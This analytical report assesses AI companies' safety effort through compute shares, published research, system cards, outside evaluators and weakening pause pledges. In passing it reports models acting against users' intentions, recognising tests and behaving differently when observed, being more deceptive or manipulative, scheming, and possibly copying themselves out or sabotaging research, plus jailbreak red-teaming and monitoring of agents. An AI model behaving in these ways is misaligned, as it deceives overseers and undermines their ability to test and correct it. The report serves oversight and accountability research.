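| OpenAI, 2023: 20% | Computing power secured by July 2023 | Research on controlling superhuman AI |
| Anthropic, 2026: 6% | AI research and development in one week | Safety work |
| Anthropic, 2026: 12% | Research carried out by AI in that week | Safety work |
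| OpenAI, 2026: 20% | The inference being monitored | Monitoring |
| OpenAI, 2026: 5–10% | Computing power, as reported | A shift from training to safety work |

### Shares and amounts

As with staff, safety research can get more computing power while its share of the total falls. If a company triples its computing power from 100 units to 300 and raises the amount for safety from 10 to 15, safety researchers have 50 per cent more, but their share halves from 10 to 5 per cent.

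Whether safety researchers are better off depends on the kind of work they do. An interpretability experiment on a small model needs the same number of chips no matter how many data centres the company has built since, so 15 units are better than 10 for that kind of research. But testing and monitoring have to keep up with new models and additional agents. If the other 285 units go into making models more capable, safety researchers may be falling behind even as their own budget grows. People who propose that developers give a third of their budgets to safety presumably have this in mind, since that amount would rise with the total.

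Leading AI companies' computing power is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier, and expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing faster than the world supply in 2026. This growth makes the wording of OpenAI's 2023 pledge more important than it seemed at the time, because the pledge was for 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI now has ten times as much, it could give safety that pledged amount every year by setting aside 2 per cent of its current computing power.

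### Safety spending in company accounts

None of these figures is in dollars, but invented prices can illustrate what they might mean. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing power for research and uses 6 per cent of it for safety, that is $600 million. If it also employs 119 safety staff, the number Glass.ai found at Anthropic, at $1 million each, they cost $119 million. On these assumptions, counting only staff would leave out most of the safety budget. It would leave out less if chips were cheaper or the staff were much larger.

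Investors can't work out how much a company spends on safety from its financial filings unless it chooses to report that spending separately. Anthropic had filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission by late October 2026, as Mowshowitz noted, but American accounting rules require a company to report only its total spending on research and development, not how much of that is for safety. The salaries of alignment researchers and the cost of their experiments would normally be included in that total. The cost of watching for abuse by customers might be counted elsewhere, as part of running the product.

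Google DeepMind and Meta are even harder to assess in this way. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reports one research and development total that also covers its search engine and self-driving cars, and Meta's total includes virtual-reality headsets. If Google DeepMind doubled its safety budget, the increase would probably be too small to notice in Alphabet's accounts. OpenAI was heading towards a stock-market listing in August 2026, according to The Next Web, and the same accounting rules would let it combine its safety spending with its other spending.

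Accounts would also miss the cost of holding back a finished model or pausing training, which is mainly revenue that arrives later or goes to a competitor. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. The monitoring system, by contrast, requires spending, and OpenAI said it would not pass that cost on to customers. A full account of what a company gives up for safety would have to include both kinds of cost, with only an estimate for the pause.

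### The OpenAI Foundation's money

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has pledged to spend at least $1 billion within a year. This is a large sum by the standards of AI safety, but the Foundation is dividing it among several causes, and only part of it could count as safety work, even in the broad sense. The amount that reaches grant recipients may also differ from the amount pledged.

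The Foundation's grants should not be counted as part of OpenAI's own safety budget. The Foundation's wealth comes largely from its stake in the company, so it is partly fair to say that OpenAI's success funds the grants. But a grant to a university laboratory doesn't give OpenAI's safety researchers more GPUs or lead the company to delay a launch. It may still reduce the risk from AI, perhaps by more than the same money would inside OpenAI, because outside researchers can study every company's models and have less reason to withhold bad news. The Foundation would deserve credit for that, but it would not answer the criticism that OpenAI itself spends too little.

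## What published research shows about safety effort

Companies that keep their safety headcounts and budgets private still publish some of their safety research. Papers are dated and list their authors' employers, so outsiders can count them without asking the company. The companies also point to their research when critics say they do too little. In December 2025, after a Future of Life Institute study found that the companies' safety practices fell short of global standards, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company shares its "safety frameworks, evaluations, and research" and invests heavily in frontier safety research (The Star, *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, 2025).

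Papers are an output of the staff and chips a company puts into safety work, and the company decides which ones to release. Paper counts are therefore a better guide to which problems a company is willing to write about than to how hard it is working on them.

### Which problems the companies write about

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released from January 2022 to July 2024. They defined safe AI development as building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident. This is close to the narrow sense of safety work, and it leaves out research on fixing models already in use. They attributed a paper to a company if it appeared on the company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. They found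 80 papers, fewer than three a month from the three companies combined.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
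| Safety of many interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 |

The largest category includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use. Based on what companies stand to gain from each topic, Delaney and colleagues expected three to stay neglected. The first was model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave so that they can test remedies on them. These do little for a company's products, and a court might be more likely to find a company negligent if its own experiments had shown that its models could be dangerous. The second was the safety of interacting systems, where it may be unclear whose system caused the harm. The third was safety by design, the search for new kinds of AI that are safer from the start, for example because mathematicians can prove something about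 their behaviour. Such systems might at first be less capable than those companies already sell.

Companies may have been working on topics for which the table shows zero papers. The search missed work such as Google DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI systems cooperate, for reasons such as a title without the right keywords or a first author from another organization. The first version of the study also omitted some relevant papers because of a fault in the code, which Delaney and colleagues later corrected. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both running monitors on their own AI agents, a form of control work, on which the study had found no papers.

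Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a much broader definition that covers a model's whole life, including its effects on people after release. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 with at least one author from five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) or six American universities. They then searched for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", and had an OpenAI model check whether each matching paper was really about safety or reliability. This left 1,178 papers, 383 of them from the companies.

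The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing. Only 4 per cent of their generative AI papers touched on risky settings or problems that arise in use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The universities published a little over twice as many papers as the companies overall, but 53 on misinformation compared with the companies' eight. Six company papers dealt with behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion. None dealt with addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots, though families were already suing over such attachment. Strauss and colleagues found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but they used the same keywords for both groups.

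A company may still study such problems without publishing the results. OpenAI has probably studied how attached its users become to ChatGPT. The lack of papers matters more here than in interpretability, because university researchers can study the inside of a small model themselves but need OpenAI's data to study how millions of people use ChatGPT. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have good commercial reasons to withhold such data, since detailed records of harm could be used against them in court.

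### What they have published since

The companies published work on some of these gaps in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, set teams of researchers to find out what it was, and later released an open-source version for others to practise on. Delaney and colleagues had thought companies would avoid building this kind of model organism. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own alignment tests on each other's models and both published the results, even though each risked being embarrassed by a competitor.

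In 2026 Anthropic's researchers described how its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and written working attacks, sometimes for under $50 a run. The paper gave others a warning they could act on, though it was also good publicity for the model. OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses of its systems that it has stopped, and the Future of Life Institute listed this reporting among the company's strengths in July 2026. The reports are research on what happens after release, but they cover deliberate misuse. Strauss and colleagues had complained that company disclosures concentrate on such misuse and neglect the harm that ordinary commercial use can do.

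### Safety's share of what companies publish

Delaney and colleagues counted only safety papers, so their figures can't show how much of a company's research is about safety. Strauss and colleagues counted generative AI papers on all topics and divided each one among institutions according to its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, 16 per cent of the companies' papers were about safety or reliability, compared with 12 per cent of those from leading American universities. A defender of the companies could fairly cite this small difference, though it covers only published research.

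Like staff counts, the percentages depend heavily on the definition used. ETO's *AI safety*, a tally kept by a research group at Georgetown University, counts 646 safety articles from Carnegie Mellon University from 2019 to 2024, and 1,955 from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley together, with joint articles counted more than once. Strauss and colleagues found 795 for those four and two others over a similar period. Their count is lower partly because they looked only at generative AI.

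A smaller study, Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), tried to compare the leading companies using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications page. He had a Google model estimate, from the title alone, how likely each item was to be about safety, then fitted a curve over time for each company. Safety's share seemed to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. Finke had expected Anthropic to do best, and he concluded that its reputation for safety mostly dated from around 2023.

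The evidence for Anthropic's decline is weak. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year. Finke added in the version he posted for discussion that the companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. A commenter then pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. He agreed to include them in a second version.

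That omission could account for the whole decline. In an invented example, Anthropic put 20 posts on its main site in an early year, 12 of them about safety, and 40 in a later year, 16 of them about safety, so the safety share fell from 60 to 40 per cent. If the alignment blog carried another 20 safety posts in the later year, the true share was 36 out of 60, which is 60 per cent again. An omission of this size is plausible, because the commenter listed 15 missing posts and added "and many others".

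Finke said the study measured something accurately, but that its connection to what he wanted to know was doubtful. Another commenter thought the connection was too weak to be useful. He wrote that the important question is what fraction of work on frontier language models is about safety, and that companies publish little of that work. Finke replied that he would have expected the successful results to come out after about six months. The commenter said that companies rarely share research that helps improve their best models.

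### How selective publication changes the share

If the commenter is right, safety's share of published research could be several times its share of all research. For example, a company might have 100 research projects, ten on safety and 90 on capabilities. It might publish 80 per cent of its safety work, because that work is good for its reputation and useful to others, but only 10 per cent of its capabilities work, because the rest would help its rivals. A reader who counted the resulting eight safety papers and nine capabilities papers would conclude that 47 per cent of the company's research was about safety, when only 10 per cent was.

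To correct for this, we only need to know the ratio between the two publication rates. In the example, the company does one safety project for every nine on capabilities, and a safety project is eight times as likely to become public, so eight safety projects become public for every nine on capabilities. We can also work backwards from the published ratio to the actual one. Here is what the 16 per cent that Strauss and colleagues found would mean under different assumptions.

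| How often companies publish safety work | Safety's real share of research |
|---|---|
| Eight times as often as other work | 2% |
| Twice as often | 9% |
| Equally often | 16% |
| Half as often | 28% |

Nobody outside the companies knows which row is right, but the upper rows seem more likely for work on frontier models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size, data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. A company that withholds its model's size is unlikely to publish the methods that improved the model.

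Published research can also understate a company's share of safety work. If 30 of a company's 100 projects are on safety, but it publishes only three of them for fear of helping attackers or alarming customers, and publishes 14 of its 70 capabilities projects, safety will make up 18 per cent of its published work instead of 30. Delaney and colleagues suspected that something like this happens with robustness research, because a paper on how to defend a model may also help people attack it.

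One of Finke's commenters raised a further complication with Google DeepMind. It does a lot of science that has little to do with language models, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, and it can publish this without helping its competitors. Suppose it has ten safety projects, 40 on making language models more capable and 50 in other sciences. If it publishes eight of the safety projects, four of the capabilities projects and 40 of the science projects, safety is 15 per cent of its papers. Leaving out the science papers raises that figure to 67 per cent, although safety is only 20 per cent of its work on language models. The estimate gets much worse because the science papers had been offsetting most of the effect of the unpublished capabilities work.

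PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that Google had reassigned most of the original authors on its AlphaFold protein papers within the past year. If Google DeepMind publishes less science as a result, safety's share of its papers will rise even if its safety researchers publish no more than before.

### Tighter rules on publication

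There is fairly good evidence that Google DeepMind has become more selective about what it publishes. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several staff members before they could publish, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Strauss and colleagues, who cite the newspaper's report, found that the number of published papers fell between 2023 and 2024, especially steeply at Google DeepMind, though they thought its shift from pure research to building products was probably part of the reason.

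An embargo on strategic papers should mainly affect capabilities work, so by itself it would make Google DeepMind's published research look more focused on safety. But Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said the company had also held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Some of that could well be safety research, since much of safety testing consists of finding models' weaknesses. Finke also heard from safety researchers he knew at Google DeepMind that it was harder there to get resources or permission to publish. His account is second-hand, and he doesn't say how many people he spoke to.

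Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can release because they worry about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report described by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

Other AI companies seem to be withdrawing from academic publishing as well. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen by 2024. The industry papers had become more thorough in documenting their methods. But these figures cover the whole industry and all AI research, so they can't show whether frontier developers are publishing less on safety.

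### Whether the research reaches the models

All these counts weight papers equally, whether a paper took 30 people two years or one intern a summer. Counting citations instead would give more weight to influential papers. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the universities.

But a few famous papers can dominate a citation count. The dataset recorded 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's generative AI research. OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions has about 13,000 citations, but the dataset included only an early version with none recorded. People cite that paper largely because it helped make chatbots useful, which is different from making them safe.

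Influential research can also be far from protecting anyone. Nearly a quarter of the papers that Delaney and colleagues collected were on interpretability. In one of the best known, Anthropic's researchers located concepts such as deception and power-seeking inside a medium-sized model and changed its behaviour by turning them up or down. They said they had shown only that the approach might plausibly help with safety. Some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers doubted that even successful interpretability would be enough, arguing that "detection is not prevention".

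To judge whether a method has reduced any risk, we would have to know whether the company used it in a released model and what difference it made. Companies seldom disclose this. The clearest success is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began as a safety technique but also had by far the strongest commercial case. Outsiders can't tell whether most of the other published methods are used in products or have been forgotten. A company could easily clear this up by listing, with each new model, which of its published safety methods it used.

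Some safeguards that companies certainly use hardly appear in the literature. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers about moderation and filtering in their database.

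## Safety tests, outside evaluators and written commitments

Filters and other safeguards get little attention in research papers, but developers describe them in system cards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the first half of 2026, is a good example. OpenAI has since built more capable models, but we know more than usual about how GPT-5.5 reached the public because the Future of Life Institute reviewed the model's system card for its July 2026 index and asked OpenAI how outsiders had tested the model.

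### GPT-5.5 from testing to release

Before testing a model, a company has to decide which dangers to test for. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. It rates a model High if the model makes existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical if the model opens up new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

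The list is public, but OpenAI's reasons for leaving a danger off it are harder to check. For instance, the GPT-5.5 card includes no manipulation tests, although Google DeepMind and Anthropic tested their own models for manipulation at about the same time. One of the institute's reviewers complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't discuss how they choose them.

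OpenAI tested GPT-5.5's ability to carry out cyberattacks with professional-level hacking puzzles, 15 simulated networks to break into, and an open-ended search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. The model did so well on the puzzles that its scores could no longer show improvement. It was better than earlier models at carrying out an attack from start to finish. But it couldn't produce a complete working attack on well-defended real software by itself, so OpenAI rated it High rather than Critical.

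A poor score might mean that a model lacks an ability, or only that the testers failed to bring it out, which they call "elicitation". OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a computer with hacking tools already installed, tested a version that refused fewer requests, and allowed many attempts at each puzzle. A model that solves a puzzle on one try in ten has a 72 per cent chance of solving it at least once in twelve independent tries. OpenAI scored the puzzles on twelve attempts but at least one of its other hacking tests on a single attempt, so readers need to check the rules for each test before comparing results.

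Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but failing one doesn't show that it lacks the ability, however good the elicitation, because the model may later succeed with better tools or a bigger budget. OpenAI acknowledges this by describing the results of its tests of AI research ability as a lower bound on what the model can do. A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold. To conclude that it hasn't, OpenAI also has to judge how far the model's real ability might exceed its score, and the public mostly has to trust that judgement.

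OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 had no plausible chance of reaching its High threshold for self-improvement. Some of the evidence came from tests on 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments and 20 problems that had each taken up at least a day of its senior staff's time. These tests are realistic, and the model is less likely to have seen the answers than with a public benchmark, but outsiders can't rerun them.

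The most direct way to find out whether a model would help an attacker is a human uplift trial, which compares how well people do a relevant task with and without the model. None of the nine companies ran one on the flagship model that the institute assessed. Anthropic had run two on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The lack of newer trials may be partly because they are slow, and Anthropic alone released several new models in 2026. Without them, the companies have to infer from a model's test scores what a person could do with its help.

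OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.5 would act against its users' intentions. Using records of its own staff's work with coding agents, it had the new model redo parts of that work with simulated tools and graded how serious any misbehaviour was. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 "slightly more misaligned" than earlier models, but found no high-severity misbehaviour. The company deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result.

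However, a model might behave better if it recognises a test. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use, even when it didn't say so. Mowshowitz quotes this finding in *Claude Opus 4.6* and agrees with Anthropic that it was not yet distorting the results much. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, he reports that Anthropic's measures gave conflicting results on whether this awareness had grown in the later model. Anthropic responded by piloting internal testing and using test environments that it believed the model couldn't distinguish from real use. The results looked good, but their reliability depends on whether that belief is correct.

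Because GPT-5.5 had a High rating, OpenAI's framework committed the company to extra security and to safeguards against misuse. Two outside organisations, Gray Swan and FAR.AI, looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI also offered $25,000 to the first outsider to find a single jailbreak that worked on all five of its test questions about biological risks. Participants had to keep their findings confidential.

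The public therefore learns that people attacked the safeguards, but doesn't learn in detail how the safeguards work. This seems reasonable, since attackers can read system cards too. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body outside the company, saw the design of OpenAI's monitoring system and the reasoning of the models that run it.

Before OpenAI decides whether to release a model, its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff from across the company, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee can reverse their decision. The institute wants OpenAI to end the leaders' power to override the group. That power isn't always dangerous, because leaders can also use it to be stricter than the group advises. But outsiders could judge how much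 the group's advice counts only if OpenAI published it, including any advice its leaders rejected.

A company can release a model with safeguards instead of withholding it. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. With such a release, public safety depends more on whether the safeguards hold than on limits to what the model can do.

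### Thin and late system cards

xAI's model card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, shows how much a company can leave out. xAI tested the model's hacking ability with two standard benchmarks. It reported no tests of AI research ability and no testing by outsiders. It did disclose that Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor, but it assigned the model no level of risk. A reader can look up Grok's scores but has no way to tell what score would have stopped the release.

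Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a test of whether AI can find flaws in real software. The company presented the score as a measure of capability and drew no conclusion about risk, whereas Anthropic used the same test to assess the risk from Claude Opus 4.7. A list of companies that test for hacking ability could include both despite this difference. The institute found no mention of dangerous-capability evaluations for the flagship models of DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

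Mistral objects to this kind of comparison. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the company's reply that it publishes its models' weights, so businesses can build in the controls they need and outsiders can scrutinise the models. This argument has some merit, since anyone can test such a model without a contract, and more deeply than OpenAI lets its own evaluators test. But outsiders can begin only once the weights are public, when Mistral can no longer withdraw the model if a test goes badly.

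A model card can also come late. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later, so people used the model for those weeks without one. Google's cards were more detailed by 2026, but for some of the detail on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google referred readers to a longer report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and that the card's summary didn't mention them. For the purposes of its safety framework, Google regarded Gemini 3 Pro as its last new flagship. How much a company publishes about a model can depend on whether the company considers the model new.

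Anthropic relies on earlier models in a similar way. In May 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. Two months later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said that this model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. If the comparison is right, it is a good reason not to worry much about the new model. But anyone checking the reasoning also has to check the older assessment, and any mistake there could carry over to the later models.

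### The terms for outside evaluators

In the institute's survey, Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside tests of its model before release. The other four companies that replied had commissioned some for their models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. The table combines their answers with what the institute found in their system cards.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
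|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested | UK and US government bodies, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | UK government body | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and others |
| Deepest access | Model without refusal training or filters; its reasoning visible | Unreleased version; its reasoning visible | Filters off in the tester's field | Model without refusal training or filters |
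| Longest continuous access | 2 to 3 weeks | Not given | 2 to 3 weeks | Not given |
| Payment | Credits for using the model; pay offered | Not given | Pays for evaluators' time | Not given |
| Publishing | Pre-release findings need approval | After company review | Company publishes its own summary | Not given |
| Outside tests finished before broad internal use? | No | Not given | Not given | Yes |

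None of the three companies that answered the survey's question about access had given evaluators access to a model's weights or internal activity, the deepest level listed. Testers who could retrain a model might bring out abilities that prompting alone would miss, so these restrictions limit how much a negative result can prove. No single evaluator had more than two to three weeks, and a tester who finds a serious problem in the last few days may have no chance to check whether the company has fixed it.

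Payment alone is not a strong reason to distrust an evaluator, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, and skilled testers need an income. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results and that some evaluators decline to be paid. It listed the two government bodies and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, as having no financial ties to it, but did not list Apollo, Irregular or SecureBio.

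Even when payment doesn't depend on the results, a company can choose whom to hire next time. Apollo tested models for three of the four companies, and Irregular and SecureBio each did so for two. An evaluator with so few possible clients has a reason not to upset any of them. But the companies would have trouble replacing a respected evaluator.

The rules on publishing are a bigger problem. OpenAI's evaluators can test a model again after release and publish what they find without asking permission. But they must keep what they learn before release confidential unless OpenAI approves, even though those findings could still affect the decision to release the model. METR published an assessment after OpenAI reviewed it, and reported that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. Some findings stay private because the evaluator prefers it, as with certain government tests.

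OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over the text of their own cards. OpenAI lets evaluators check its summaries for factual accuracy, but an accurate summary can still leave out the most worrying finding. For GPT-5.5, Apollo "did not find evidence" of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models it used for comparison. A reader would want to know how risky those models were and what else Apollo wrote. A company could settle this by promising in advance to print an evaluator's own report without redactions. The survey offered that option, but none of the three companies that answered the question chose it.

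The timing of OpenAI's outside tests seems inconsistent with its own view of the risks. OpenAI told the institute that a model with strong hacking abilities could be dangerous inside the company, because it might copy itself out or sabotage research. Yet evaluators finished testing GPT-5.5 only after OpenAI's staff were using it widely. The evaluators had received early versions, so they may have done some of their work before then, and OpenAI runs a monitoring system on its internal coding agents. Still, OpenAI's own reasoning implies that the tests should be complete before broad internal use begins. Meta said that it completed its tests before that point.

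All of these evaluators ran their own tests. The institute found no company that had brought in independent experts to check the company's tests. A government team that tries to make GPT-5.5 break into a simulated network learns about the model, but not whether OpenAI ran its own 16 attempts on each network as described. Legally required audits and evaluators who work inside the companies could check this.

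### What safety frameworks commit companies to

The best safety frameworks consist of if-then rules that tie each level of dangerous capability to the protections a company must have in place. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, assigns a higher level of security against theft to a model that could automate AI research than to one that could only speed it up. It also has an earlier alert threshold to give the company time to prepare.

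The companies set their thresholds at very different levels of harm. xAI counts a misuse event as catastrophic if it causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with new laws, its threshold is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would pass both thresholds, but OpenAI would not count it as severe harm unless it also injured thousands or did enormous economic damage.

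In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion.

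| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while nobody yet knows how to do parts of the risk analysis. Most companies had no risk officer of the kind banks have, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Most wrote little about how they would discover unforeseen dangers, and they tended to offer research plans instead of protections against losing control of a model.

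Much of the problem with companies' written commitments is their wording. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for their most important decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise by discussing one, even if it never pauses.

The 18 per cent measures what companies have committed to in writing, not how safely they behave. The invented company Birch, which has an impressive framework that nobody consults, could therefore score near the top. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The combined score of 54 per cent is good evidence that companies could commit to more, because at least one company has already made each of the commitments behind it. It is weaker evidence that a single company could keep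 all of them at once.

Some of the scores are also out of date because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published new versions in April 2026. Anthropic now promises a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its procedures, though not of whether the results were safe. The institute's reviewers still found vague thresholds and weak oversight in July. Their review was not entirely independent of the study by Stelling and colleagues, however, because the institute used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, the nonprofit where that study was done.

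### The retreat from pledges to pause

A framework also needs a rule for a model that becomes dangerous before the protections are ready. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. The promise applied regardless of what competitors did. According to the institute's reviewers, all four had weakened or dropped their own versions of it by July 2026.

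Anthropic had committed to pausing even if nobody else did. Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, it has promised only to consider a pause, depending partly on its competitors. It can now justify going ahead partly by comparing its own risks with theirs. If that comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve. Anthropic's reasoning is that rivals will create much of the risk whatever it does.

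OpenAI's April 2025 framework contains a similar argument. If other companies' systems have already raised the level of risk, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards. It must announce the change publicly, show that the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and keep its safeguards more protective than the others'. OpenAI did keep a provision for halting development at the Critical level.

The reviewers judge that Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The company still requires the "appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk before a public release, but the institute could not tell which body, if any, could stop a release against the executives' wishes. At Meta, the chief AI officer or a director who reports to him decides on releases, and the board has no stated power over them. The institute reports no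 reason from either company for weakening its commitments. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed in 2025 that some commitments had become weaker without clear justification. They pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakening without a log of changes.

Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that its panel includes several prominent people who share its concerns. This is a good reason to be cautious about the panel's grades. It matters less for the claim about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a policy.

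### Whether one company should pause alone

The case against pausing alone is that it hands the lead to companies that care less about safety. Customers and researchers would move to a rival, and the cautious company would lose its influence over how others behave. Its safety researchers might also lose access to the most advanced models, which they most need to study. The pause might do little to reduce the total risk.

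The strength of the argument depends on the danger. If three rivals already sell a model that can do the same harmful thing, holding back a fourth protects few people. But the first company to reach a threshold can't use this defence, because nobody else offers the ability yet. The argument is also weak for a model that might break out of its own developer's systems, because stopping work on that model removes that risk even if other companies are running risks of their own.

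Another problem arises when every company reasons this way. Suppose four companies each add two percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, for a total of about eight. Each can truthfully say that if it alone stopped, the total would still be about six, or perhaps more if its rivals sped up. So all four continue and the total stays at about eight, although a joint pause would have brought it close to zero. The reviewers worried that conditions based on competitors encourage a race to the bottom. OpenAI's conditions partly guard against this, but a company that only has to be safer than its rivals faces a lower standard when those rivals become less safe.

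A company can pause without giving up the race. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and Anthropic later delayed its next model by at least six weeks. A company could probably keep its lead through a pause of a few weeks, though it might not through one that lasted until someone had solved alignment. These episodes also show that a company with a weakened pledge may still stop when it is worried enough. But the public can no longer predict when a company will stop or tell whether it should already have done so.

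A conditional pledge could restore some of that if it were specific. A company might promise to stop at a stated threshold as soon as two named rivals had agreed to do the same. This would address the worry about losing the lead and give the rivals a reason to agree. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But their support depended on well-funded developers in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. According to the institute, the proposals did not define what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

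## Scorecards of openness and safety

Few people have time to compare every developer's system cards, safety frameworks and survey answers, so some researchers condense them into scores. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers what companies disclose about their models, and the AI Agent Index covers what they disclose about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also grades how responsibly the companies behave. All three depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish.

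### What companies disclose about their models

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as GPT or Claude, that people can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a company one point for each indicator on which it had made enough information public. Thirty-four indicators concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern how people use it. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then respond, and they gained almost ten points on average by correcting or adding to their disclosures.

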